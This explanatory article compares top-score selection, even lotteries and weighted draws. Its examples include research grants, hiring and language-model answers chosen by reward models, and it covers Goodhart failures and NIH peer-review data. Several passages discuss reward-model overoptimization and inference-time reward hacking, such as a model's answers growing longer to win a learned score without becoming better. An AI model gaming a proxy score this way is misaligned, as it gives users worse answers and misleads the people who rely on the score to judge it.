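# Randomizing among good-enough options as a defense against proxy overoptimization

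## What does it mean to pick at random among good-enough options?

Randomizing among good-enough options means setting a standard, keeping every option that meets it, and drawing the winner or winners from those by lot. Several research funders award grants this way. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed similar rules for systems that would otherwise pursue the highest available score. In both cases, nobody can see an option's real worth when choosing, so the choice rests on a score that is partly wrong, and the top-scoring option may rank first because of the error.

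### One choice under three rules

Suppose a funder has money for ten grants and 100 proposals, which reviewers have scored. Suppose also that a language model has written 100 candidate answers to a question, a program has scored them, and the user will see one.

The most familiar rule is to pick the options with the highest scores. The funder pays for the ten highest-ranked proposals and turns down the eleventh, even if it scored only half a point below the tenth. The rank at which the budget runs out is called the funding line. For language models, the same rule is called best-of-n. The system generates n answers, scores them all, and returns the highest-scoring one.

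An even draw uses the scores only to decide which options enter the pool. If 30 proposals meet the standard and there are 10 grants, each proposal has a one in three chance of getting one, whether it barely passed or scored highest. If 30 answers pass and one is drawn for the user, each has a one in 30 chance of being chosen.

A weighted draw lets the odds rise with the score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines a rule of this kind for language models, soft best-of-n, which picks answer i from the n candidates with probability

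Pr(i) = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and λ, the temperature, sets how much a difference in score counts. At λ = 1, an answer that scores one point above another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. At λ = 10, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. As λ shrinks toward zero, the rule approaches best-of-n. As λ grows, it approaches an even draw over all 100 answers, including bad ones, because soft best-of-n has no minimum standard. A designer can add one by discarding the answers that fail it before weighting the rest.

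These rules differ in how hard they select. A common measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the results from the base distribution, which is the distribution of options before any selection, such as a model's ordinary outputs. Zero means no change. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. For an even draw from the top 30% of the base distribution, it is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

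### What the score stands for

True value is what a selector wants but cannot observe when it chooses. A proxy is the measurable score it uses instead. For the funder, the proxy might be the reviewers' average mark, and the true value might be what the project would add to knowledge. The funder may learn the true value of the projects it paid for years later, but it will probably never learn the true value of the rest.

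For the language model, the proxy usually comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the usual method, in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and report which they prefer. In the standard statistical model of these reports, called Bradley–Terry, the chance that an annotator prefers answer i to answer j is 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)), where R is true value and β is the amount of noise in the judgments. Two equally good answers are each preferred half the time, and an answer that is better by β is preferred about 73% of the time. Developers then fit a network to many of these comparisons and use its output as the score.

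Nobody can observe true value directly, so experimenters need a stand-in for it. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as proxies on the large model's judgments of up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They could then select on a small model's score and check the result against the large one. Because the stand-in is itself a learned score, this design measures how well one network imitates another, not how far either departs from what people want.

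Overoptimization means selecting so hard on a proxy that true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. It is easy to confuse with the winner's curse, a milder effect that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* using auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item. Similarly, the best-scoring of 100 answers is probably worse than its score suggests, though it may still be the best of the 100. With overoptimization, picking the top-scoring of 100 answers gives a worse result, on average, than picking the top-scoring of ten. A selector affected only by the winner's curse should lower its expectations and keep taking the top score, but one that is overoptimizing should change its selection rule.

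Overoptimization is not guaranteed. Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, given some regularity assumptions, average true value either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Which happens depends on where the proxy's errors lie.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this pattern, and the case for randomizing is quite different for each.

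*Regressional* failure is the simplest kind. Anyone who selects on an imperfect score also selects for the error in it. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gains something, because height and ability are correlated, but its players will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as true value plus random noise, and regard some failure of this kind as unavoidable. Suppose true value and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. A proposal that scores 20 points above average is then worth 10 points above average in expectation, and one that scores 10 above is worth 5. Both are worth less than their scores suggest, but the higher-scoring one is still the better bet. Choosing between them by lottery gives up expected value, so it needs some other justification, such as fairness or cost.

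When the noise has a known structure, the remedy is to correct the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives an extreme example in which true values cluster within a few points of zero and the instrument adds or subtracts 10 at random. A reading of 10.4 almost certainly comes from a true value of 0.4, and −9.1 from a true value of 0.9. Correcting the scores identifies the better option, which both the raw ranking and a lottery can miss.

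*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy tracks true value over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well up to the speed its makers designed it for, and read too low beyond that. A learned score can fail in the same way, because its data come mostly from ordinary cases and selecting hard for high scores favors unusual ones. The case for randomizing is strongest here. *Embedded Agency* compares the options to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the highest score might turn up only bad apples. The argument holds only if bad options are rare in the pool. If the selector sets the standard so high that mostly rotten apples pass, picking at random among them doesn't help.

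*Causal* failure occurs when someone tries to change an outcome by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Carrying an umbrella, for example, will not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a version for language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, so a reward model learns to favor length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Choosing at random, with equal probability, among answers that meet the standard would help only a little, because those answers will still be longer than average. The real fix is a score that responds to information. Weaker selection does add less useless length, though, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones.

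*Adversarial* failure involves other agents with their own aims. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A lottery removes the reward for exceeding the standard, but leaves the full reward for meeting it by a trick. It can also create a new way to cheat, since an applicant who submits fifty disguised copies of one proposal gets fifty chances to be drawn.

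According to *Embedded Agency*, these failures tend to appear in roughly this order as selection gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a rule that works well under light selection has not yet been tested against the failures that worry alignment researchers most.

Setting a cutoff does not by itself prevent regressional or extremal failure. Both arise in Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, where the selector fixes a cutoff and permits every option at or above it. Protection depends on how high the cutoff is and how the selector chooses among the options that pass.

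### Satisficing leaves the last step open

The idea of accepting what is good enough goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* replaced the usual fine-grained scale of payoffs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might count $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

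Simon argued for satisficing because people have limited computation and information. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations, and found that a player looking for a clearly good move could manage by examining fewer than 100. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) explained that a satisficer stops searching at the first alternative that meets their level of aspiration, which rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon's argument does not require the score to be misleading at the top, and it loses much of its force once a reward model has scored all 100 answers, because the search is already done. Later research does not support satisficing in general either. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) report in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, that under risk satisficing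 typically does worse than optimizing.

"Accept anything above the standard" also leaves open which acceptable option to take. Simon conceded that his procedure does not guarantee a unique solution, and he added supplementary rules. One was to take the first satisfactory alternative. Another, in his worked example of a house sale, was to take the highest of the day's offers above the acceptance price. Neither rule picks at random. If all 100 proposals are available at once, taking the highest one above the standard is the same as the top-score rule.

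The effect of taking the first acceptable option depends on how the options are ordered. A language model that generates independent answers one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one is already picking at random from its acceptable answers, with common answers more likely than rare ones. A funder that reads proposals in order of arrival and funds the first acceptable one favors early applicants, so it would need a lottery to pick at random. Randomization is then an added step with its own drawbacks, and it needs a separate justification.

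Some recent work on language models uses a good-enough standard but doesn't focus on choosing at random. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people find most answers acceptable once a score such as harmlessness passes some threshold. With one reward model, a threshold of −12 seemed to be enough. This is evidence that maximizing every score may be unnecessary, but not that a random acceptable answer is better than the best-scoring one.

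### Who draws lots, and the question that follows

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some of its grants by lot in 2013, and funders in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain have since tried versions of the idea. *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from CoARA, a coalition that works on reforming research assessment, describes several designs. In a modified lottery, reviewers screen the proposals and the funder draws from those that pass. Other funders pay for the outstanding proposals outright and draw only from those near the funding line. The guide justifies lotteries by citing reviewer fatigue, bias and the cost of ranking proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart, but does not list overoptimization as a reason. CoARA concedes that the effects of lotteries remain largely unknown.

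In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer for AI alignment. It is a rule that samples at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, called it a formalization of satisficing. The motive was fear of what a powerful optimizer might choose when maximizing an incomplete objective.

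The two groups arrived at similar rules for different reasons, and success with noisy human scores may not be evidence of success with learned scores under strong optimization. A funder chooses among a fixed set of proposals that people hope to carry out. A developer can raise n from 100 to 100,000 by using more computation, or train the model directly against the score. If reviewers' errors are mostly noise, grant lotteries test randomization against regressional failure, where it has the least benefit in true value, while the alignment proposal depends on how well randomization works against extremal failure. Grant lotteries could still show whether people can set a sensible standard, and how much value is lost by drawing at random when the top-ranked options really are better.

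## Is noise in the scores a sufficient reason to draw lots?

Noise alone is not a sufficient reason to draw lots. When all the scores are equally noisy, the top-scoring option still has the highest expected value, so a lottery is justified only if some other benefit outweighs the loss from sometimes picking a lower-scoring option.

### The winner disappoints but is still the best bet

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. The chosen option still turns out worse than its estimate on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. The same effect among competing bidders in an auction is called the winner's curse.

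The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value, and write w for the winner and b for the option that is really best. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because the winner cannot be better than the best option. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the winner. The right-hand side is the best option's error, which averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

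The winner's estimate can be far above its true value. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option has a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The winner's estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, according to the revised figures in Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), and the winner is the best option 73% of the time.

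An even draw among the three options would remove the disappointment, because an estimate picked without regard to its size is right on average, but it would not improve the choice. If all three options are worth zero, the one drawn is also worth zero. If they are worth −1, 0 and 1, a draw picks the best one only 33% of the time.

Errors do less harm when they move all the estimates together. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always err in the same direction, it is too high only half the time and the curse disappears. A strict reviewer who marks every proposal down therefore leaves the ranking intact, but the ranking becomes unreliable when strict reviewers read some proposals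 and lenient reviewers read others.

### What an even draw costs

Suppose true value and score both follow bell curves with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the correlation between them is r. An option with score s then has an expected true value of r × s. The highest of 100 scores averages about 2.51, so picking the top-scoring option gives an expected true value of about 2.51r. The top 20 scores average about 1.39, so drawing evenly from those 20 options gives about 1.39r.

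| Correlation r | Top-scoring option | Even draw from the top 20 | Cost of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

However noisy the score, the draw never does better on average than picking the top-scoring option. At every positive value of r, it keeps about 55% of that option's advantage over a random pick from all 100. The loss from drawing lots shrinks toward zero as the score becomes uninformative, but only because that advantage shrinks too. At r = 0.1, a lottery is worthwhile if it brings some other benefit worth more than 0.11 standard deviations of true value. At r = 0.9, the other benefit would have to be nine times as large.

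A funder with ten grants loses less per grant by drawing lots than a selector with a single prize does, because funding the top scorers would also mean going down to tenth place. The ten highest-scoring proposals are worth about 1.73r each, and ten drawn at random from the top 20 are worth about 1.39r each. At r = 0.5 the difference is 0.17, less than a third of the loss in the single-prize case.

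These results depend on expected true value rising steadily with the score, so they apply to regressional failure but not to extremal failure.

### With a known model, some fixed choice is always optimal

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove a much more general result that does not require bell curves (Proposition 2.1). A funder sees a set of reviews, ranks the proposals, possibly at random, and funds the top k. The funder knows the joint probability distribution of the reviews and the proposals' true qualities, and its payoff can be any function of the ranking and those qualities. Under these conditions, there is always a rule without randomness that achieves the highest possible expected payoff.

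Given any set of reviews, the funder can work out each possible ranking's average payoff over everything the true qualities might be. There are finitely many rankings, so at least one has the highest average. A lottery's expected payoff is a weighted average of the average payoffs of the rankings it might produce, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The funder can therefore do at least as well by choosing the best single ranking. Repeating this for every possible set of reviews gives a complete rule with no lottery.

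Because the payoff function can take any form, the result applies to a funder that is averse to failures or wants a varied set of projects. These preferences may change which proposals the funder should pick, but they don't make a draw necessary. The result does allow lotteries as tie-breakers, since tossing a coin between two rankings with exactly the same expected payoff doesn't reduce that payoff.

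Goldberg and colleagues apply the proposition to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which uses a probability model of reviewer error to decide which proposals enter its draw. They argue that if the funder believes that model, the draw may lower its expected payoff. That is a fair criticism of a lottery meant only to pick better projects. But a funder that draws lots because it thinks near-equal applicants deserve equal chances values the procedure itself, and a payoff that depends only on rankings and true qualities doesn't include that value.

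### Scores of unequal reliability

The best fixed choice may not be the option with the highest raw score. Suppose the proposals in a competition have true values with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, and a single reviewer's mark has an error variance of 3. One reviewer gives proposal A an 8. Nine reviewers give proposal B an average of 7, which has an error variance of only 1/3 because their independent errors partly cancel.

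The remedy is to shrink each score toward the overall average, by more when the score is less reliable. With normal errors, the expected true value is

average + [variance of true value / (variance of true value + error variance)] × (score − average)

For A, the fraction is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and the expected true value is 5.75. For B, the fraction is 0.75 and the expected true value is 6.5, so B should rank first. An even draw between them has an expected true value of about 6.1, which is better than picking A on its raw score but worse than picking B. In a study that compared the lottery only with the raw ranking, the lottery would do better, but the better rule of ranking by expected true value would go untested.

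With many options, small differences in reliability can make choosing the highest estimate worse than drawing lots. Suppose 99 options are worth 0 and one is worth 0.1, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1 for the 99 and 1 for the better option. The better option then has the highest estimate only about 0.7% of the time, while an even draw over all 100 would pick it 1% of the time. This happens because noisier estimates are more likely to be extremely high.

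When every score is equally reliable, shrinking moves them all by the same proportion and their order stays the same. In the 100-option table, it therefore changes only the selector's expectations.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, and it eliminates the optimizer's curse if the model is right. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. A hierarchical model partly answers this objection by treating the options as members of one group and estimating the group's average and spread from the scores. Smith and Winkler used such an analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) is a retrospective on that later paper by one of its coauthors. The estimates are still only as good as the assumptions about how reviewers err.

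Goldberg and colleagues tested several selection rules, including lotteries, on simulated reviews in which some reviewers are stricter than others. In one version, modeled on Swiss grant competitions, ten reviewers each marked 80 of 350 proposals and the funder wanted the best third. Ranking by raw average marks did much worse than the lotteries, which corrected for each reviewer's strictness. Ranking by scores with the same corrections did about as well as the lotteries. The raw ranking did worse because it ignored known differences between reviewers, and randomness contributed little to the lotteries' success. The simulation favors correction in one respect, because it generated the reviews from the same model that the rules used to correct them.

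### Reasons that go beyond noise

Goldberg and colleagues do support lotteries for a funder that lacks a trustworthy probability model. Such a funder has only a range of plausible quality for each proposal and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Suppose two proposals have overlapping ranges and there is money for one. If the funder settles on A, the worst case is that B is better, which leaves no chance of funding the better proposal. A coin toss guarantees a one in two chance of funding the better proposal, whichever it is. Their MERIT algorithm extends this reasoning to thousands of proposals.

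This argument holds only if the funder has no reason to think one option is better than another. A funder that cares about average results should fund A if it thinks A is even slightly more likely to be better. Goldberg and colleagues reply that models of reviewer error have performed poorly in practice, and that funders rarely have the data on true quality needed to check them. They accept that a funder with a model it trusts may skip the draw.

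Preparing for the worst does not always lead to a lottery, either, even when the errors are unknown and the decision-maker needs only a good-enough option. Ben-Haim discusses robust satisficing, in which the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can absorb the most error before falling below it. Suppose the minimum is 5. An option with an estimate of 8 and an error unit of 3 can absorb one unit, while an option with an estimate of 7 and an error unit of 1 can absorb two, so the second is more robust. A coin toss between them can absorb only 1.25 units, measured by its average outcome. Randomizing gives no protection in this model because both options can turn out badly at once. In the two-proposal example, the coin toss offers a guarantee because A and B cannot both be the worse one.

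Lotteries may also have advantages when the highest scores are misleading, when candidates change their behavior in response to the rule, or when a full ranking takes more effort than it is worth. Misleading scores alone are not an exception to Proposition 2.1, because a selector that knew the score at which true value begins to fall could pick the option nearest that score. A draw is useful when the selector suspects such a point exists but doesn't know where it is.

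### Learning from options that would otherwise go untried

Proposition 2.1 leaves out the effect of each choice on later ones. In practice a funder runs another competition the next year and can use what it learns from this year's grants to make better decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point out that a selector sees outcomes only for the candidates it selects, so if it always takes the highest scorers, it never finds out whether it was right about the rest.

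Suppose a funder makes one grant a year for ten years. Projects of a familiar kind are worth 10 each. Projects of an unfamiliar kind have a one-third chance of all being worth 17 each and a two-thirds chance of all being worth 5 each, so their expected value is 9. Funding one unfamiliar project shows what all projects of that kind are worth. The expected totals over ten years are as follows.

| Rule | Expected total |
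|---|---|
| Always fund the kind with the higher expected value | 100 |
| Fund an unfamiliar project in the first year, then whichever kind is better | 120 |
| Toss a coin each year until an unfamiliar project wins, then fund whichever kind is better | 118 |
| Toss a coin every year, whatever the results | 95 |

The rule that looks best in any single year gives up 20 points because the funder never tests its low opinion of unfamiliar projects. A coin toss recovers nearly all of that. A deliberate trial does slightly better, as Proposition 2.1 implies when the whole ten-year plan is treated as a single choice. The coin toss is still attractive because the funder doesn't have to work out which experiment to run or how much it is worth. That calculation is easy with two kinds of project, but it may not be feasible with hundreds of proposals that differ in many ways.

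A funder that draws lots and ignores the results ends up worse off than one that never experimented, as the last row of the table shows. Slow results also reduce the benefit of experimenting. If it takes five years to learn how good each project is, trying an unfamiliar one in the first year gains about 11 points instead of 20.

Shrinkage can make the problem worse. It pulls the scores of uncertain options toward the average, which is right for a single decision but steers a funder away from promising proposals that few people know how to judge. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, raise a similar concern about hiring, where a single algorithm tends to favor familiar types of candidates over new types about which less is known. A selector can respond by adding a bonus to the scores of uncertain options or reserving some places for a draw.

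A draw has one advantage over a hand-picked experiment. When chance alone decides which members of the pool get money, the winners and losers are otherwise alike on average, so the funder can measure the grant's effect by following both groups and comparing their results. The funder can also estimate r within the pool by checking whether winners with higher scores had better results. Neither comparison requires a correct model of reviewer error. But both are limited to the pool, so a draw among proposals near the funding line gives no information about proposals that reviewers rejected at the start.

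The argument is weaker for language models. Once a model has written 100 answers, a developer can pay people to judge any of them, including those no user will see, so outcomes are missing only if the developer can't afford to collect them. The developer can learn as much by sending a random sample to annotators as by sending a random answer to the user.

### Many selectors with the same errors

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but if every employer relies on the same score, the same error affects every application. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. Jain and colleagues measure the harm by the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every selector rejects.

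Suppose three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all three take the top 25 on a shared score, 75 people get no interview. If each employer independently draws 25 at random from the top 50, anyone in the top 50 has a one in eight chance of being passed over by all three, and about 56 of the 100 applicants get no interview.

Jain and colleagues study a milder rule that gives half the places to the highest scorers and fills the rest by a weighted draw among the people around the cutoff. In a simulation where merit followed a bell curve and there were places for a quarter of the applicants, this reduced expected utility by about 2% and the exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were more than two selectors. They also tried the rule on Swiss data from 2003, where the aim was to direct help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Usefulness,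 measured as the share of selected people who did stay unemployed that long, fell by 0.8%. These losses are far smaller than the 45% in the 100-option example because the strongest candidates don't enter the draw.

The moral premise comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good and that giving someone a chance of getting it partly satisfies their claim. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a kidney and another has 49%, Broome would object to giving the second no chance of receiving it. The philosopher Brad Hooker replies that a lottery between people with very unequal claims would itself be very unfair, and Jain and colleagues limit the draw to middling cases partly for that reason. These arguments don't apply to a language model's candidate answers, because the answers have no claim to be shown.

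Hedden and Raghavan dispute the exclusion argument even for people. If the three employers are filling 75 jobs and each person can take only one, 25 applicants end up without a job whether the employers share a score, use different scores or draw lots, so randomizing changes only who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an interview has some value of its own, such as practice, but think that value is often small. They find that whether a shared score is more likely to shut out an entire social group depends on assumptions about the biases of the available algorithms. Their objection seems right for jobs and for any project that needs funding only once. The exclusion argument is stronger where one person can benefit from several selectors' decisions.

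Shared errors may also lower the quality of the people selected. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions that hold for some standard models of noisy rankings, each firm does better with the algorithm at some levels of accuracy, whatever the other firm does, even though both would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators.

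A second, independent ranking helps because it contains new information. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee with two posts to fill. After ranking the candidates and hiring the first, it can either hire the runner-up or rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day and hire whoever comes first. Under their conditions, ranking again is the better choice. A random draw also makes firms choose different people, but it does so by moving down the shared ranking without any new evidence about who is good. The result therefore supports separate evaluations but not lotteries over a common score. Hedden and Raghavan add that combining all the separate algorithms into one could match or beat using them separately, though they are unsure whether that is practical.

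Firms can also respond to a shared score without randomizing. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), total welfare can improve greatly when firms choose interviewees strategically instead of all inviting the top scorers. A lottery would also spread the invitations, but more crudely.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the quality lost to a shared ranking. It proves that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the result, for any number of firms. This still allows a loss of up to half, so the bound is mainly useful for ruling out larger losses. It also requires, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Ordinary noise meets this condition, but a score that systematically ranks bad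 options above good ones violates it, and if the violation is severe enough, the loss has no limit.

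## How finely can peer reviewers rank good research proposals?

Peer reviewers can rank good proposals only roughly. Projects with better scores produce more on average, but scores predict the outcome of any single project poorly. The value lost by drawing lots depends on how strongly scores correlate with true value among proposals good enough to enter the pool. That correlation may be much lower than the correlation among all proposals.

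### Better scores go with better results

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study of this question in 2015, and Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces it with explanatory notes. They followed 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded from 1980 through 2008 under the R01, its main grant for research projects. A committee of experts scores each proposal, and NIH converts the result into a percentile score that ranks the proposal among those the same committee reviewed that year, where lower is better. NIH generally funds proposals in this order until the money runs out, so most grants in the study had good scores. The average was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.2.

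Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those publications through 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications. They left out rejected proposals because funding itself may help researchers publish, which would make it hard to tell how much of the difference between funded and rejected proposals reviewers had foreseen.

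A simple comparison of scores and results could still mislead, because some fields cite more than others, older grants have had longer to collect citations, and reviewers may just reward applicants with strong records. Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages. The table shows the drop in output associated with a score one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse.

| Controls | Drop in citations | Drop in publications |
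|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Committee, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus the applicant's publication record | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| The same, plus experience, earlier grants, institution and demographics | 14.8% | 7.3% |

After Li and Agha controlled for publication records, adding more details about the applicants made almost no difference. Reviewers therefore seem to notice something in a proposal that the applicant's record does not show.

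With all controls included, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 16% fewer papers among the most-cited 5% of their year. The drop was larger for more highly cited papers, at 19% for the top 1% and 22% for the top 0.1%.

Reviewers showed much of this ability among the best-scored grants. A grant with a score near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than a similar applicant's grant with a score near 10, which is as many such papers as the average grant produced. The difference between scores of 20 and 30 was only 0.0004. The score had no visible relation to the number of papers in the least-cited 20%, so reviewers added more by spotting exceptional projects than by avoiding weak ones.

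### The same data can look almost random

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) questioned whether this pattern could help a funder that has to turn down many good proposals. By then NIH seldom funded anything beyond the 20th percentile, and some of its institutes stopped near the 10th. Fang and colleagues re-analyzed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better in Li and Agha's data.

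Each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer publications. For citations, r² was 0.0078, meaning that a straight line through the scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09.

Fang and colleagues also divided the grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the other half, with a tie counting as 0.5. Perfect scoring would give an AUC of 1 and random scoring 0.5, and the percentile scores gave 0.54. Moreover, 17% of the grants with a score of 0, the best possible, produced no citations.

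Grants with percentile scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. From the 3rd percentile to the 20th, grants with neighboring scores did not differ significantly in citations. Fang and colleagues concluded that most applications in this range are indistinguishable by later citations. They suggested that reviewers could save effort by identifying the top 20% and letting NIH choose among those at random or according to its own priorities.

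### Why the two teams disagree

Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of scores, since Li and Agha included grants beyond the 40th percentile. Mixing excellent proposals with mediocre ones does make reviewers look more accurate. But the blog Nintil finds this explanation implausible because Li and Agha's curves also slope among the best-scored grants. One of Li and Agha's checks supports this objection. Among grants with scores of 15 or better, each point worse went with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the whole sample.

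Another possible explanation is the age of the grants. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while tighter budgets meant that newer grants needed better scores. Newer grants could therefore have both better scores and more citations even if reviewers had no insight. This is a fair objection to Fang and colleagues' slope, which was not adjusted for the year of award, but a weak one to Li and Agha, who compared grants from the same committee and year and found about the same drop in citations as before.

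The teams also measured citations differently. A few grants receive a huge number of citations, so the average in the full sample was 291 while the median was 116. Fang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the raw counts, which gives these few grants great weight. Li and Agha estimated percentage changes, so a fall from 400 citations to 340 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 85. *What does peer review know?*, a literature review from New Things Under the Sun, suggests that this difference explains much of the disagreement. The review favors Li and Agha's approach for such skewed data, but argues that both analyses show that scores are not very informative.

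### A weak correlation can still matter to a funder

Much of the disagreement disappears once the slope and r² are distinguished. The slope measures how much average results change with the score, while r² depends on how widely individual results scatter around that average. At 9.6 citations per point, grants at the 5th percentile would average 96 more citations than grants at the 15th, about a third of the overall average of 291. But citations had a standard deviation of 574 across all grants, so comparing two individual projects usually won't reveal the difference.

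The lack of significant differences between neighboring percentile scores is weak evidence that grants with those scores perform equally well. Each score had roughly 5,000 grants, and their citation counts varied so much that the difference between two neighboring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations. The expected difference is 9.6 citations, so a test would usually miss it even if it were real. Over many percentile points, these small differences could add up to a large one.

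Suppose a funder can pay for half of the proposals in the top 20%. The better-scored half averages about five percentile points better than the whole group, so funding it would yield about 48 more citations per grant than an equal-chance lottery, or roughly a sixth of the average. Li and Agha's estimate for scores of 15 or better is similar, at about 14%. Part of this gain comes from the few proposals with the very best scores, so a lottery among only the remaining proposals would give up fewer citations.

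"Indistinguishable" is therefore too strong a word for these proposals. A funder that wants the most citations would still gain modestly by following the ranking.

### Smaller studies and the stimulus grants

Studies of single NIH institutes have mostly found a weaker link between review scores and research output than Li and Agha did. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of just over 400 renewal grants at one institute that found no correlation between score and publications. With so few grants, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.09 more than half the time. Danthi and colleagues (2014) studied 1,492 heart-research grants and found no steady relationship between percentile score and any citation measure, according to Wang (2026) in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Sample size does not explain that result as easily.

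Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, suggest that some studies may find no correlation between review scores and output because they divide output by the grant's budget. Danthi and colleagues measured output per dollar and found no correlation, as did Doyle and colleagues (2015) in a study of 1,755 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health. When Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) re-analyzed NIH data without dividing by the budget, they found a moderate correlation.

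A funder with a fixed budget has good reason to care about output per dollar, but this measure favors small grants if doubling a grant's budget less than doubles its output. It may also hide differences in quality, because NIH cuts budgets more for proposals with worse scores. Two grants could therefore produce the same number of citations per dollar even if reviewers correctly identified the stronger project.

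The 2009 economic stimulus provided a better test because it gave NIH $1.7 billion for projects that it would normally have rejected. According to New Things Under the Sun, Park, Lee and Kim (2015) found that regular projects produced 13% more publications than stimulus projects. A regular project had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% for a stimulus project. Regular projects still did better after Park and colleagues adjusted for money. Nintil quotes figures showing that they produced 17.9% more publications per dollar, and that their publications per dollar had 12.5% more impact.

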